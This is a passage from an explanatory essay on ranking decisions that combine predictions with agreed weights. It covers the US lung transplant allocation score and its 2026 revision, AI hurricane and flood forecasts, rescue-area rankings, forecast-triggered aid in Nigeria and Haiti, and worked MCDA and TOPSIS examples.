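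OPTN then asked the public to compare the criteria in pairs, using the analytic hierarchy process. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part, of whom 44% were transplant hospital staff and 31% were patients. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise. The table shows their answers, with six groups of participants counted equally, beside the weights implied by the old rules and the weights OPTN adopted.

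| Criterion | Implied by old rules (%) | Public exercise, 2020 (%) | From March 2023 (%) | From May 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 7 | 18 | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant survival | 3 | 19 | 25 | 23.61 |
| Age | 4 | 22 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Distance or placement efficiency | 81 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 5 | 18 | 15 | 14.17 |
| Earlier living donation | – | 11 | 5 | 4.72 |

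(For adult donors, the old rules' 4% for age favoured adults over young children. The later weights favour patients under 18.)

The averages don't show how sharply the groups disagreed on some criteria. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, ranked priority for past living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. Only transplant hospital staff put medical urgency first. Counting the six groups equally was also a value judgement, because it gave a person in a small group more influence than a person in a large one. Alcorn warned the committee that the exercise was not an opinion survey.

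The lung committee, made up mostly of transplant specialists, had done the same exercise. When it met in October 2020, staff translated both sets of answers into exchange rates (OPTN, 2020, minutes). Under the old rules, one fewer expected day on the waiting list counted as much as being 1.2 nautical miles closer. The public's answers implied 27 miles and the committee's implied 47. One member found these distances unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the comparisons had included numbers.

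That is a serious criticism because participants had to say how much more important urgency was than efficiency without knowing how many days or miles were at stake. The definition of post-transplant survival caused a similar problem. Participants judged survival to one year, and several committee members said they would have answered differently about long-term survival. The final score covers survival over five years, so nobody could simply carry over the exercise's weight for survival.

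The argument about children was over values. Some members appealed to "fair innings", the idea that everyone should have a chance at a similar length of life, so a 14-year-old should come before a 50-year-old. Others replied that only about half of recipients under 18 live for five years, so an adult might gain more from the same lungs. In an informal poll, 13 of 15 members ranked access for children above medical urgency.

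Before settling the weights, the committee asked for simulations. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system on US lung transplantation*, replayed 2018 and 2019 under the old rules and under six sets of weights, ten times each. The old rules led to an average of 435 deaths on the waiting list. The new weights led to far fewer:

| Waiting-list survival compared with post-transplant survival | Efficiency 10% | Efficiency 15% | Efficiency 20% |
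|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 260 | 269 | 280 |
| Twice the weight | 231 | 236 | 247 |

OPTN chose equal weights and 10% for efficiency. *Impact of incorporating long term survival for calculating transplant benefit* (2022) had concluded that equal weights and a five-year horizon could improve long-term survival. In simulations, OPTN's choice led to 29 more deaths on the waiting list than the option with the fewest, but more lungs went to people likely to live long after a transplant. The share of recipients aged 65 or over fell from 36% to between 30% and 33%. The simulations showed this trade-off much more clearly than an eight-minute questionnaire could.

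### Deadlines and a disputed change

The committee spent 2019 and much of 2020 selecting criteria and building rating scales, and the score took effect more than two years later. As in the flood town, the weights have to be ready beforehand, because donor lungs last only hours outside the body. The computer then only has to calculate the scores.

Hospitals take much longer than the computer. At a meeting in November 2025, a member of the lung committee explained that each hospital has an hour to answer the first notification and then 30 minutes for each patient (OPTN, 2025). Working through the first 20 places could therefore take at least 11 hours.

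Organ procurement organisations sometimes skip down the list instead. An HRSA representative told the meeting that these organisations had allocated about 15% of lungs out of sequence in 2024. In *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that this practice was growing and was associated with medically complex lungs going to less urgent patients. Skipping can save lungs that would otherwise go to waste, as one committee member argued, but it also passes over people ranked higher under the agreed weights.

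HRSA linked the increase to the new score. Wider sharing brings more hospitals into the top places, which makes each list slower to work through. The OPTN board asked the committee for changes, and the committee reviewed simulations of several. In the simulations, raising the weight on efficiency to 15% and making the distance scale steeper reduced the median number of hospitals in the first 25 places from 16 to 14 and cut travel by about 100 nautical miles. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the simulation's margin of error.

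The committee voted 12 to 0 to leave the score unchanged and monitor it, partly because out-of-sequence allocation was already falling. When asked for a second choice in case the board insisted on a change, nine members picked the 15% option and three abstained. Three days later the board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to OPTN (2025).

The new weights took effect in May 2026 and expire after twelve months unless the board adopts or replaces them. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that every other part of the score shrank in proportion. The change in weights was enough to put Sam ahead of Ruth. With the 2023 weights and the new distance scale, Ruth would lead by 31.7 to 30.8.

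Patients and doctors objected. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) criticised the board for overriding its experts and voting before any public consultation. According to the Foundation, the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation argued that the board had not shown that the remedy would work. In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha called the weights the wrong tool because the board had taken points from hard-to-match patients to solve an operational problem.

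Sinha's objection seems right about the slow replies, since OPTN could shorten the deadlines without changing anyone's medical priority. But the HRSA representative also had a point that allocation should be orderly rather than arbitrary, because a patient gains little from a high score if the organisation skips the list. Published weights at least gave both sides something definite to argue about, since patient groups could see which criteria had lost points and how many.

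### Deaths before and after the score

Far fewer people have died waiting since the score began. Mary Raddawi and colleagues at Columbia University studied 24,368 patients listed since February 2015, and presented the results at a conference in 2025. OR Manager's *Lung transplant waitlist deaths drop under new composite allocation system* (2025) gives these percentages of patients who died or came off the list:

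| Period | All patients | Most urgent 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2017 | 11.2% | 34.6% |
| November 2017 to March 2023 | 8.4% | 22.2% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 4.1% | 6.5% |

The middle period began when OPTN widened the area from which patients had first access to lungs. The hazard of death or removal in that period was 2.1 times as high as in the first year of the new score (95% confidence interval 1.75 to 2.52). Before the middle period, it was 3.3 times as high. For the most urgent patients, the hazard was 4.8 times as high in the middle period and 8.0 times as high before it. This group had only 1,239 patients across all three periods, so its confidence intervals are wide. The American Thoracic Society's *Waitlist Deaths Dropped Under New Lung Transplant Allocation System* (2025) reports that these patients were only three times as likely to die before 2017 as under the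 new score.

The whole country switched on the same day, so no patients stayed under the old rules for comparison. Other changes around the same time, such as the larger supply of lungs, could also have reduced deaths. Surgeons performed a record 3,404 lung transplants in 2024, according to the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, compared with about 2,500 a year in Valapour and colleagues' simulation of 2018 and 2019. With a third more transplants, fewer people would die waiting under almost any ranking. The *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* (2025) describes the rise in transplant rates in 2023 as continuing an existing trend.

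The patients and the care they received may have changed too. Raddawi's comparison goes back to 2015, and the middle period includes the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic. Other researchers have used shorter windows, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Early outcomes of lung transplantation under the composite allocation score system* (2025) compared patients listed between May 2022 and December 2023. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* finds that early studies generally report higher transplant rates and lower waiting-list mortality, and that short-term survival after transplant did not fall.

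In simulations that kept the number of transplants almost constant, deaths on the waiting list still fell by 40% under the weights that OPTN chose. This suggests that the score itself accounts for a good part of the improvement, although nobody can say exactly how much.

However, the same simulations were badly wrong about blood type. They predicted that patients with type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors, would receive transplants at least 19% faster. According to Sinha, their transplant rate fell after the launch, and the simulations were wrong because they underestimated the effect of no longer giving priority to patients with the same blood type as the donor. OPTN gave type O patients more points in September 2023. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (2025) estimates that this raised their transplant rate from 40% to 52% of the pre-correction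 rate for type A patients.

Long-term survival was a main reason for giving post-transplant survival more weight in the score. Nobody can yet judge the score on that measure, because the first patients to receive lungs under it will not reach five years after transplant until March 2028.

### How prediction errors reach the ranking

The predictions behind the old lung allocation score were often poor. *Application of artificial intelligence and machine learning in lung transplantation* reviews a study by Brahmbhatt and colleagues, who compared the score's forecasts of death within a year of a transplant with actual deaths. The forecasts overestimated the risk, especially for patients with higher predicted risks. The old score therefore underestimated how much the sickest patients would gain from a transplant.

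The invented patients show how such an error can change who gets the first offer even when everyone accepts the weights. Suppose the model predicts that Ruth will live 1,100 of the 1,826 days after a transplant, but the right figure is 1,150. The extra 50 days would raise her score from 33.6 to 34.2 and move her ahead of Sam. Any underestimate of more than about 30 days would lose her the first offer, and the committee would not find the mistake by debating the weights.

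Errors in predicted waiting-list survival can do more damage, because the rating curve is steepest for the sickest patients. *Assessing the Accuracy of the Lung Allocation Score* (Dussault, Parker and colleagues, 2021) found that miscalibration grew from 10 days in the lowest-risk tenth of patients to 70 days in the highest-risk tenth. If Ruth would live 170 days without a transplant instead of the predicted 100, she should get 4.5 points for urgency, not 9.2. The difference is as large as the entire weight on blood type. For a patient with 300 expected days, an error of 10 days changes the score by only 0.15 points.

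The lung committee had already decided to refit the models on more recent patients, so today's errors may be smaller. But some causes of error are hard to remove. *Mitigating selection bias in organ allocation models* explains that when a patient receives a transplant, nobody learns how long that patient would have lived without one. Survival after a transplant is known only for the patients whom doctors chose to operate on. The flood town's records of past evacuations had the same gap.

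More flexible models didn't solve the problem in Brahmbhatt and colleagues' study, which tested two machine-learning methods and a model built from characteristics that clinicians had chosen. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, each model gave the higher risk to the patient who died between 55% and 62% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Fewer than a quarter of the patients classed as likely to die within a year did. Predictions for three years were generally worse.

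This is awkward for a score that looks five years ahead. The committee had good reason to care about long-term survival, since almost all recipients now survive the first year. One member objected that data available at the time of the transplant can't predict whether a patient will live five years. Both views can be right, because an outcome can matter even if it is hard to predict.

Using a calibrated model is a better way to deal with weak predictions of post-transplant survival than lowering the criterion's weight, which would misstate how much people value long-term survival. When a calibrated model can't distinguish between two patients' chances, its predictions for them are similar, so the criterion has little effect on their order. The danger is a model that predicts large differences without enough evidence. Brahmbhatt and colleagues found this fault in the old score, whose calibration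 slope was 0.38. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means that the predicted risks are too far apart.

### Livers and predicted benefit

In the lung score, criteria other than survival have more than half the weight. The United Kingdom's liver score relies much more heavily on prediction. NHS Blood and Transplant, which allocates organs there, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score in 2018 for most adults waiting for a liver from a donor declared brain-dead. Survival models predict how long each patient would live over the next five years with the liver and without it, and the difference largely determines who is offered the liver.

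Suppose a 30-year-old would live 1,700 of the next 1,826 days (five years) with a new liver and 1,400 without it, a gain of 300 days. A 62-year-old would live 1,500 days with it and 900 without, a gain of 600. The older patient ranks first, which seems reasonable if the younger one can safely wait. But the score excludes life after the fifth year, and the transplant might give the younger patient decades more. Doctors and patients in Britain have criticised the score for disadvantaging younger adults.

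The forecast's five-year limit works as a value judgement about how much later years count, though it looks like a technical detail. No existing weight covers those years, so officials who wanted to give them more importance would have to change what the model predicts or add another criterion.

The lung score also counts survival only up to five years and gives a 25-year-old no points for age, so it has the same weakness for young adults. For children, OPTN addressed this with a separate, explicit criterion worth 18.89 points, and people can argue that this is too many or too few without knowing how the survival models work.

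## Disaster forecasting in use, and how the choice is then made

Surgeons in the United States transplant lungs every day, so OPTN can see how its weights perform and adjust them. Large disasters are much rarer, and each one gives officials a different set of options. AI already supplies forecasts and maps in many of these disasters. Forecasters, officials and rules agreed in advance then determine which warnings, evacuations or payments follow.

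### Hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using several new AI models as guidance in 2025, including one it developed with Google DeepMind. Traditional weather models start from current conditions and solve the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. AI models start from the same conditions but apply patterns learned from decades of past weather, which makes them much faster (National Weather Service, *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*).

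*The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by Michael Lowry, hurricane specialist at the Florida station Local 10, reports results up to 6 September 2026. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center (NHC), compiled them. DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than any other model in the comparison, which left out the European ones. Its five-day track forecasts beat the NHC's official ones by as much as 30%. Its intensity forecasts were only about as good as the NHC's, and HCCA, which combines several models and corrects their biases, did better than both. Pacific storms probably account for most of these results, because the Atlantic had only ten named storms and one hurricane all season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

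Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida panhandle on 9 October. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports an analysis by HurriLab, a weather company. Three days before landfall, DeepMind's forecasts were within a few hours of the actual time and closest to the actual location, Destin. The traditional European and American ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day too late. A mayor in Destin who relied on them would have expected at least one more day to prepare than she had.

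According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), the European weather centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than its traditional model in 2025 but showed essentially no skill in predicting intensity. An official could have used it to estimate whether a storm would arrive, but not how much damage it would do.

NHC forecasters compare the models, write an official forecast, and deliberately change it more gradually than the models do. They want to know that a shift is a real trend before they move the forecast far, because a steady forecast makes evacuations easier to plan. Local 10 reports that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts shifted back and forth while the NHC moved its track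 steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

A forecaster who smooths a forecast partly makes the users' decision for them, because changing plans is harder for a town with loaded buses than for a ship that can alter course. The forecaster may also duplicate the users' own precautions. Suppose the flood town uses the dead band described earlier and evacuates only when the flood probability passes 0.557. A new model run raises the probability from 0.44 to 0.60, but a cautious forecaster publishes 0.52. The mayor keeps staging the buses, although 0.60 was high enough to justify evacuation even after allowing for the disruption of changing plans. It would be safer to publish the unsmoothed probability as well.

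Wallace Hogsett, then the NHC's science officer, advised people to follow the official forecast because it is more skilful and consistent than any single model. The 2025 and 2026 results contradict his claim about skill for track forecasts. His other reasons are more convincing. AI and traditional models make different kinds of error, so a forecaster who compares them gets a better idea of what could happen, and someone still has to explain the risks to people in the storm's path.

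Local officials then decide whether to evacuate. Google DeepMind credits its model with helping Jamaican officials prepare and coordinate evacuations before Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, and quotes the head of Jamaica's weather service on the lives saved by leaving early. This is the developer's account, and we can't tell from it how many people would have left anyway. Extra warning time is still clearly useful, and Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that its three-day cyclone forecasts were, on average, as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

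### Floods and wildfires

Google also supplies forecasts and maps for other hazards. Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, give the company's own figures:

| Hazard | What Google supplies | Longest lead time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| River floods | Forecasts | 7 days | About 150 countries |
| Urban flash floods | Forecasts | 24 hours | – |
| Cyclones | Up to 1,000 possible scenarios | 15 days | – |
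| Wildfires | Maps of active fire boundaries | None (near real time) | 34 countries |

The company works with official alert agencies in over 100 countries and shows warnings directly to people who use its products. Relief agencies use its river forecasts too.

These are maximum lead times, which don't show how often the forecasts are right. A seven-day flood forecast would be of limited use for evacuation if most of its alarms were false. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review for the European Commission, warns that a system can work well in one river basin and fail in another with different sensors or records. The flood town would therefore need the rates of missed floods and false alarms for its own river or similar ones, not just a global average.

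Wildfire agencies use AI mainly to detect and monitor fires. In *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response*, Falconer (2026) quotes Jason Fallon of the US Wildland Fire Service, who says that AI helps staff separate real fires from noise in satellite data, while fire officials still direct the strategy. Falconer gives no error rates for these systems, but cites a US Government Accountability Office warning that AI can supply inaccurate information and that data on extreme fires are limited.

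Researchers are also working on the choice itself. Léonard Boussioux and his team predict, up to two weeks ahead, how several fires would develop under different levels of firefighting. A mathematical program then recommends where to send the crews. Because the team makes a separate prediction for each level of firefighting, officials get the forecast they need for every option. But they would still have to set the program's goal by deciding how to trade off burned land, lost homes and danger to crews. Fallon doesn't think anyone knows yet how much such research will help. For example, he says, a model may leave out residents at the end of a road who have no cars, because nobody has entered that fact.

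### Deciding where to search first

After a hurricane, rescuers have to decide where to look first. Researchers at North Carolina State University have developed a model that predicts in which census tracts, the small areas used in US population statistics, the need for rescue will be greatest. The model uses census data to find people likely to have trouble leaving before the storm, for instance because of disability or lack of money, and National Flood Insurance Program data to find places at greater risk of flooding. According to NC State News' *New Tool Helps Responders ID Highest-Risk Areas for Post-Hurricane Rescue Efforts* (2026), the model should help crews plan the first 48 to 72 hours, when they arrive from all over the country with very little information.

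The first author, Patrick Leavitt, is a Coast Guard officer with experience of emergencies. In his university thesis, *Human-Centered Machine Learning for Interpretable Disaster Response Strategies*, he cites Hurricane Harvey in 2017 as an example of how lack of transport and economic hardship can keep people from evacuating.

Other tools also rank areas in an emergency. *Divide to Conquer* introduces one that uses census and hazard data to draw and rank search areas. The mapping company Esri says that before Hurricane Ian reached Florida, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) modelled where the storm might damage homes. FEMA also has an algorithm for setting priorities.

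A single ranking by "need" can hide several value judgements. Ben Rachunok, one of the North Carolina researchers, describes the model as finding tracts "where residents are most likely to require rescue". That could mean the tracts with the highest share of such residents, but crews might care more about their number, how long they can wait, or how quickly a boat can reach them. Three invented tracts show the difference:

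| Tract | Residents | Share needing rescue | People needing rescue | Extra deaths if help is a day late | Crew-hours to reach everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 4,000 | 3% | 120 | 1.2 | 20 |
| Riverside | 500 | 16% | 80 | 1.6 | 40 |
| Eastfield | 1,000 | 6% | 60 | 3.0 | 60 |

Riverside comes first by share, Northside by number of people, and Eastfield by deaths. Suppose 60 crew-hours are available on the first day. If the crews follow the ranking by share, they clear Riverside and a third of Eastfield, and prevent 2.6 deaths. If they instead rank the tracts by deaths prevented per crew-hour, they clear Northside and two thirds of Eastfield, and prevent 3.2 deaths.

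The second plan saves more lives but leaves everyone in Riverside waiting, even though residents there are individually the most likely to need rescue. Some people would call that unfair, and a better prediction wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Rachunok says responders will eventually look in every area, so the ranking mainly determines who waits. The model would be more useful if it separately reported the number of people, their medical urgency and the time needed to reach them, so rescue commanders could combine these figures themselves.

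Such a ranking is also hard to check. SAPEA points out that forecasters can compare a weather prediction with what happened, but vulnerability depends on the context and has no equally clear measure. Records of rescue requests are one possible check. *Social-Geographical Patterns of Rescue Requests During Hurricane Harvey* compares where people asked for rescue with characteristics such as age, poverty and limited English. But people without a working phone may be unable to ask for the rescue they need, so a model judged only by requests could look accurate while missing them.

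### Agreeing on the money before the flood

Relief agencies can make much of the decision before an emergency through forecast-based aid, also called anticipatory action. Governments and agencies agree in advance on an action, the money to pay for it, and a trigger, which is the forecast level at which the action starts. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) has activated such plans 57 times since 2019, according to its *Weathering the storm* (2026).

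One of the best documented took place in September 2025 in Adamawa State, in north-east Nigeria. The trigger for floods on the Benue River uses forecasts from the Global Flood Awareness System and Google's Flood Hub, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025). The decision went through these steps:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The government and its partners approved the plan |
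| 7 September | The forecasts reached the trigger level, and Nigeria's weather and water agencies confirmed them |
| 8 September | The plan took effect and released $7 million |
| Within 72 hours | WFP sent cash to people in four local government areas |
| Afterwards | The flood came as predicted |
| 25–27 November | Officials and aid workers reviewed the operation |

Anticipation Hub (2025) reports that the national agencies confirmed the forecasts before the money was released. allAfrica's *Nigeria Launches Plan to Prevent Floods During Rainy Season* describes a standing "trigger group" of weather and emergency agencies set up to bring the data together. A confirmation is most useful when it rests on separate evidence, such as local gauge readings.

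WFP's cash reached more than 83,500 people according to Anticipation Hub, or 73,370 according to WFP. In total, about 350,000 people received some kind of help, and warnings reached more than 400,000. Workers also vaccinated and dewormed more than 288,000 animals, so families were less likely to lose their income.

According to the official workshop report, *Nigeria*, on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information site, participants wanted several levels of trigger, a single method for choosing recipients, and a clearer division between work done before and after the trigger. They also wanted officials to choose evacuation sites before the rainy season. Many participants came from organisations that had run the operation, so they knew where delivery had failed. But a workshop can't show how much harm the aid prevented, because that would require comparing the people who received it with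 similar people who didn't.

The plan also covered few of the places that flooded. Floods affected 112 local government areas across the region, according to WFP, but the agency's early aid went to four. A trigger that is accurate where it applies can therefore still leave most affected people without early help. WFP also had no contingency money or food stocks to respond if the flooding got worse.

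### False alarms and missed floods

The Adamawa alarm was correct, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often the trigger would fire without a flood. The rates of missed floods and false alarms also depend heavily on how planners combine the two forecasting systems. Suppose each system predicts 80% of floods and gives a false alarm in 10% of the periods without one, and their errors are independent. Acting when either system gives an alarm would catch 96% of floods, with false alarms in 19% of the periods without one. Requiring both alarms would catch only 64% of floods, with false alarms in 1% of those periods. But both systems depend on similar weather data and tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the actual difference between the two plans would be smaller.

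Haiti's storm plan has a second trigger for storms that forecasts miss. According to CERF, the UN's emergency fund, the plan takes effect when forecasts show more than 42 mm of rain in 48 hours and winds of at least 64 knots within 230 km of the country. For a missed storm, the money can still be released once measurements show more than 70 mm of rain and winds above 50 knots, but the aid then arrives later than it should.

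The plan also has two levels, one for getting ready and one for acting. Before Hurricane Melissa, forecasts reached the first on 21 October 2025 and the second on 22 October, according to WFP. CERF paid out $4 million to support more than 100,000 people. The storm tracks came from the NHC's official forecasts. NHC forecasters were already using AI models that season, so AI may have influenced the payment even though the rule itself included no AI model.

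Other plans use measured water levels as triggers instead of forecasts. Niger's trigger is a river level of 580 cm at Niamey, where the river reached 584 cm on 11 August 2025, according to WFP. A measured level should cause fewer false alarms than a forecast, but it leaves less time to act.

The right balance depends on which action the trigger starts. In the flood town, an unnecessary evacuation takes up 30,000 person-days and causes one expected death. Cash for poor households is still useful if the flood never comes, so its trigger can reasonably have a lower threshold.

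The rules for unspent money matter too. Suppose a fund can make one payment, worth 1 if it arrives after a flood, 1.5 if it arrives before, and 0.6 if no flood follows. If the fund can keep unspent money for a later flood, where it would again be worth 1, waiting is worth 1 whether or not the flood comes. Paying at a flood probability of $p$ is better when

$$1.5p + 0.6(1-p) > 1$$

that is, when $p$ is above 0.44. If unspent money instead goes back to donors, waiting is worth only $p$, and paying early is better at any probability. Aid agencies would then have a reason to choose a trigger that fires at the slightest risk. The Adamawa review recommended funds that carry over from year to year, which would remove this incentive.

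The 1.5 in this example is a guess, but there is some evidence that early cash helps more. The International Rescue Committee ran a randomised trial in north-east Nigeria that gave some households cash before the flooding and others cash afterwards. Households paid early took more precautions, invested more in productive assets, and relied less on harmful ways of coping.

But the International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners* reports that the later payments arrived about two months late, in early November 2022, and that researchers collected the final data in December. The second group had then had the money for only about a month, so some of the difference may come from how long people had the cash rather than whether it arrived before the flood. Aid after a disaster often arrives late, so the comparison may still be realistic.

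### A trigger or a full analysis

A full MCDA during the flood would let officials reconsider the options, the consequences and the weights, and for a river flood there may be time for one. Google's river forecasts extend up to seven days ahead, and WFP delivered its cash in Adamawa within three days, so an alarm raised close to seven days ahead would leave time for a half-day workshop.

The bigger difficulty is that many options exist only if someone has prepared them. WFP had to know whom to pay and how to reach them, and it helped many recipients open their first bank accounts. Elsewhere in Nigeria, the charity GiveDirectly had enrolled too few people in 2022 and was ready to pay only after major flooding. In 2024, it enrolled 38,000 people beforehand and paid 3,250 of them before severe floods arrived. An MCDA on the day might have ranked a fifth local government area above one of the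 four in the plan, but nobody could have acted on the result in time without a list of recipients there.

Preparation helps even when the conditions for triggering a plan aren't met. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN's humanitarian office, describes a response in which earlier planning halved the usual time to release emergency money, although the plan hadn't taken effect in advance. As in the flood town, MCDA seems most useful beforehand, in this case for choosing which actions to take, where to take them and what should trigger them.

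This also exposes value judgements that a trigger can hide. In 2024, GiveDirectly's rule was to act when forecasts showed flooding across 20% of a community's area. A village with all its houses on the lowest 15% of its land could lose every home without meeting that threshold. An analysis that counted homes or people instead of land would have revealed the problem before anyone missed out on a payment. GiveDirectly partly guarded against such errors by checking the forecasts against residents' reports of water levels.

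A fixed trigger becomes unsafe when the facts behind it change. Fighting may have driven people into an area since planners drew up the list, or a bridge on the delivery route may have collapsed. Officials could use the two levels in Haiti's plan to guard against this. When the forecast reaches the first level, they could spend an hour checking whether the planned actions are still possible and would still have the expected effects. They would reopen the analysis only if something important had changed. Otherwise, the agreed action would start when the forecast reached the second level, without another debate about the weights.

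### How often each half reaches the field

MCDA has a modest record in emergencies. *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) to support decision-making during health emergencies* (Gaievskyi, Delfrate and colleagues, 2025) found 71 articles published since 2004 that applied it to health emergencies, or three to four a year. Most dealt with infectious diseases, and few with other hazards. The review found no standard way to choose criteria, set weights, handle uncertainty or involve the people affected, so a town that wants to prepare its weights before a flood has no established procedure to copy. The number of articles also doesn't show how many officials followed a ranking, or whether their decisions turned out better.

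More studies cover automation, but much of what they describe is also far from daily use. *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026) reviews 198 studies of automated, intelligent or data-driven emergency response. Few systems in operation can learn from events in real time, and most systems that can are still prototypes. People generally make the critical decisions.

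Liu and colleagues gave evidence up to two points for each of five qualities: relevance to real conditions, complete safety figures such as false-alarm rates, comparison with an alternative, variety of conditions, and clear reporting. Evidence without any safety figures couldn't receive the top grade. This is a sensible way to judge whether a system works reliably, but it doesn't measure whether the system helps people make decisions, so a fire detector could get full marks even if it didn't help anyone choose which fire to fight.

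Some of the best field evidence comes from tasks with a clear goal. Liu and colleagues report that medical drones have undergone field validation, and cite research in which drones delivered defibrillators two to eight minutes faster. Everyone wants a defibrillator to arrive sooner, so delivery time is enough to measure success, but there is no such measure for deciding whether to evacuate a town.

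SAPEA's review similarly finds that AI does best on standardised tasks with plenty of data, such as early warning and damage assessment from satellite images in common types of disaster. SAPEA considers AI poorly suited to new situations without suitable training data and to decisions that involve moral choices or trade-offs. This supports using AI for the forecasts and leaving the weights to people. But SAPEA produced the review in under six months. The review also offers guiding principles rather than ratings of particular tools, so the flood town can't use it to decide which system to trust.

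None of the disaster operations described here combined an AI forecast with formal MCDA, and there appears to be no published case of a real disaster decision that did. One could be missing from these reviews, because Liu and colleagues searched for terms related to emergencies, automation and activities such as prediction, but not for multi-criteria methods, and Gaievskyi and colleagues looked only at health emergencies. The nuclear exercises combined formal MCDA with physical models, and the lung score combines published weights with statistical predictions, but neither is a disaster decision based on an AI forecast.

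A Red Cross operation in Nigeria comes fairly close to combining forecasts with multi-criteria analysis, though without a formal method. The IFRC, the international federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, chose 16 local government areas using flood forecasts, exposure, vulnerability and expected humanitarian impact. Expected impact already depends on the other three criteria, so adding up separate scores for all four would count those three twice.

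The IFRC also chose two areas in each of eight states. This spreads help widely, but it excludes a third area in one state even if people there are in more danger than those in the areas chosen in another. Analysts could use MCDA to estimate how many more people the operation would protect without the two-per-state rule. The IFRC and its partners could then decide whether an even spread across the states was worth protecting fewer people.

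## Justifying the decision: records, disagreeing methods and legal tests

After an emergency, officials may have to explain their choice to an inquiry, a court or the families of the dead. Supporters of MCDA argue that it makes this easier because the reasons for the choice are written down. The last step is easier to explain, since anyone can redo a weighted sum. But the sum relies on a forecast that nobody can check by hand, and someone who follows the whole calculation may still think the weights were wrong.

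### What a record must hold

Suppose the town stages its buses at a flood probability of 0.45. If the forecast is calibrated, a flood will follow on 45% of such nights, and about 4 people will die in each flood. An inquiry that looks only at the deaths will conclude that the mayor chose badly, even if staging was the best choice given what she knew. To judge her fairly, the inquiry needs to know what information she had when she decided.

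This is what a usable record might look like, with invented details, on a night when the mayor overruled the ranking:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 45% chance of a flood, issued at 02:00, using gauge readings up to 01:30 |
| Consequences | 4 deaths if the flood comes while the buses are waiting (engineer's range: 2 to 6); other estimates attached |
| Weights | 0.8 on deaths and 0.2 on disruption, so one death counts as 10,000 person-days; set by the town council in March |
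| Method | Weighted sum, on scales ending at 20 deaths and 50,000 person-days |
| Options excluded | Staying in place, which is worse than staging on both criteria; boats, because none can arrive before 06:00 |
| Ranking | Staging 0.850, evacuating 0.840 |
| Sensitivity | Evacuating comes first if the flood probability is above 48.6%, or if a death counts as more than 13,125 person-days |
| Decision | Evacuate; the mayor, 02:10. Late buses would have to pass the chemical works, which may flood first. No criterion covers this |

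The record should state when the forecast was made, because a probability of 0.45 at 02:00 may have become 0.6 by 03:00, and an inquiry could otherwise blame the mayor for ignoring a figure that didn't exist yet. It should also name the person responsible for the weights, because somebody has to defend them. Excluded options are easy to forget, but they should be recorded too because people often ask about them afterwards (for example, why nobody sent boats).

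Software can fill in everything except the last entry, much as RODOS could already write its own reports. The mayor only has to add a sentence or two. She should do it that night, because reasons people give months later, once they know the outcome, are much weaker evidence of what they were thinking.

She should also give a reason when she follows the ranking. If she has to explain only departures from it, following it becomes safer for her career, even when it is worse for the town. Some of the trauma clinicians described earlier worried about legal trouble if they ignored a recommendation.

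### Two methods, two answers

A complete record shows only that the decision followed from one method. The strongest objection to the claim of transparency is that another respectable method can give a different answer from the same data. In 1989, Triantaphyllou and Mann tried to use such methods to find out which method was best, and each one recommended a different method.

In the flood town example, the methods disagree at $p = 0.45$. The weighted sum ranks staging first, by 0.850 to 0.840, while TOPSIS, the distance-based method, ranks evacuation first.

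TOPSIS first has to put deaths and person-days on a common scale. The usual way is vector normalisation, which divides each figure by the square root of the sum of the squares in its column:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_k x_{kj}^2}}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the figure for option $i$ on criterion $j$. The three options lead to 1, 1.8 and 9 expected deaths, so the divisor for deaths is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1.8^2 + 9^2} = 9.23$. The divisor for disruption, in thousands of person-days, is $\sqrt{30^2 + 19.5^2 + 22.5^2} = 42.27$. The method then multiplies the results by the same weights as before, 0.8 and 0.2.

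| Option | Deaths, scaled and weighted | Disruption, scaled and weighted | Distance from best | Distance from worst | TOPSIS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate now | 0.087 | 0.142 | 0.050 | 0.693 | 0.933 |
| Stage buses, decide later | 0.156 | 0.092 | 0.069 | 0.626 | 0.900 |
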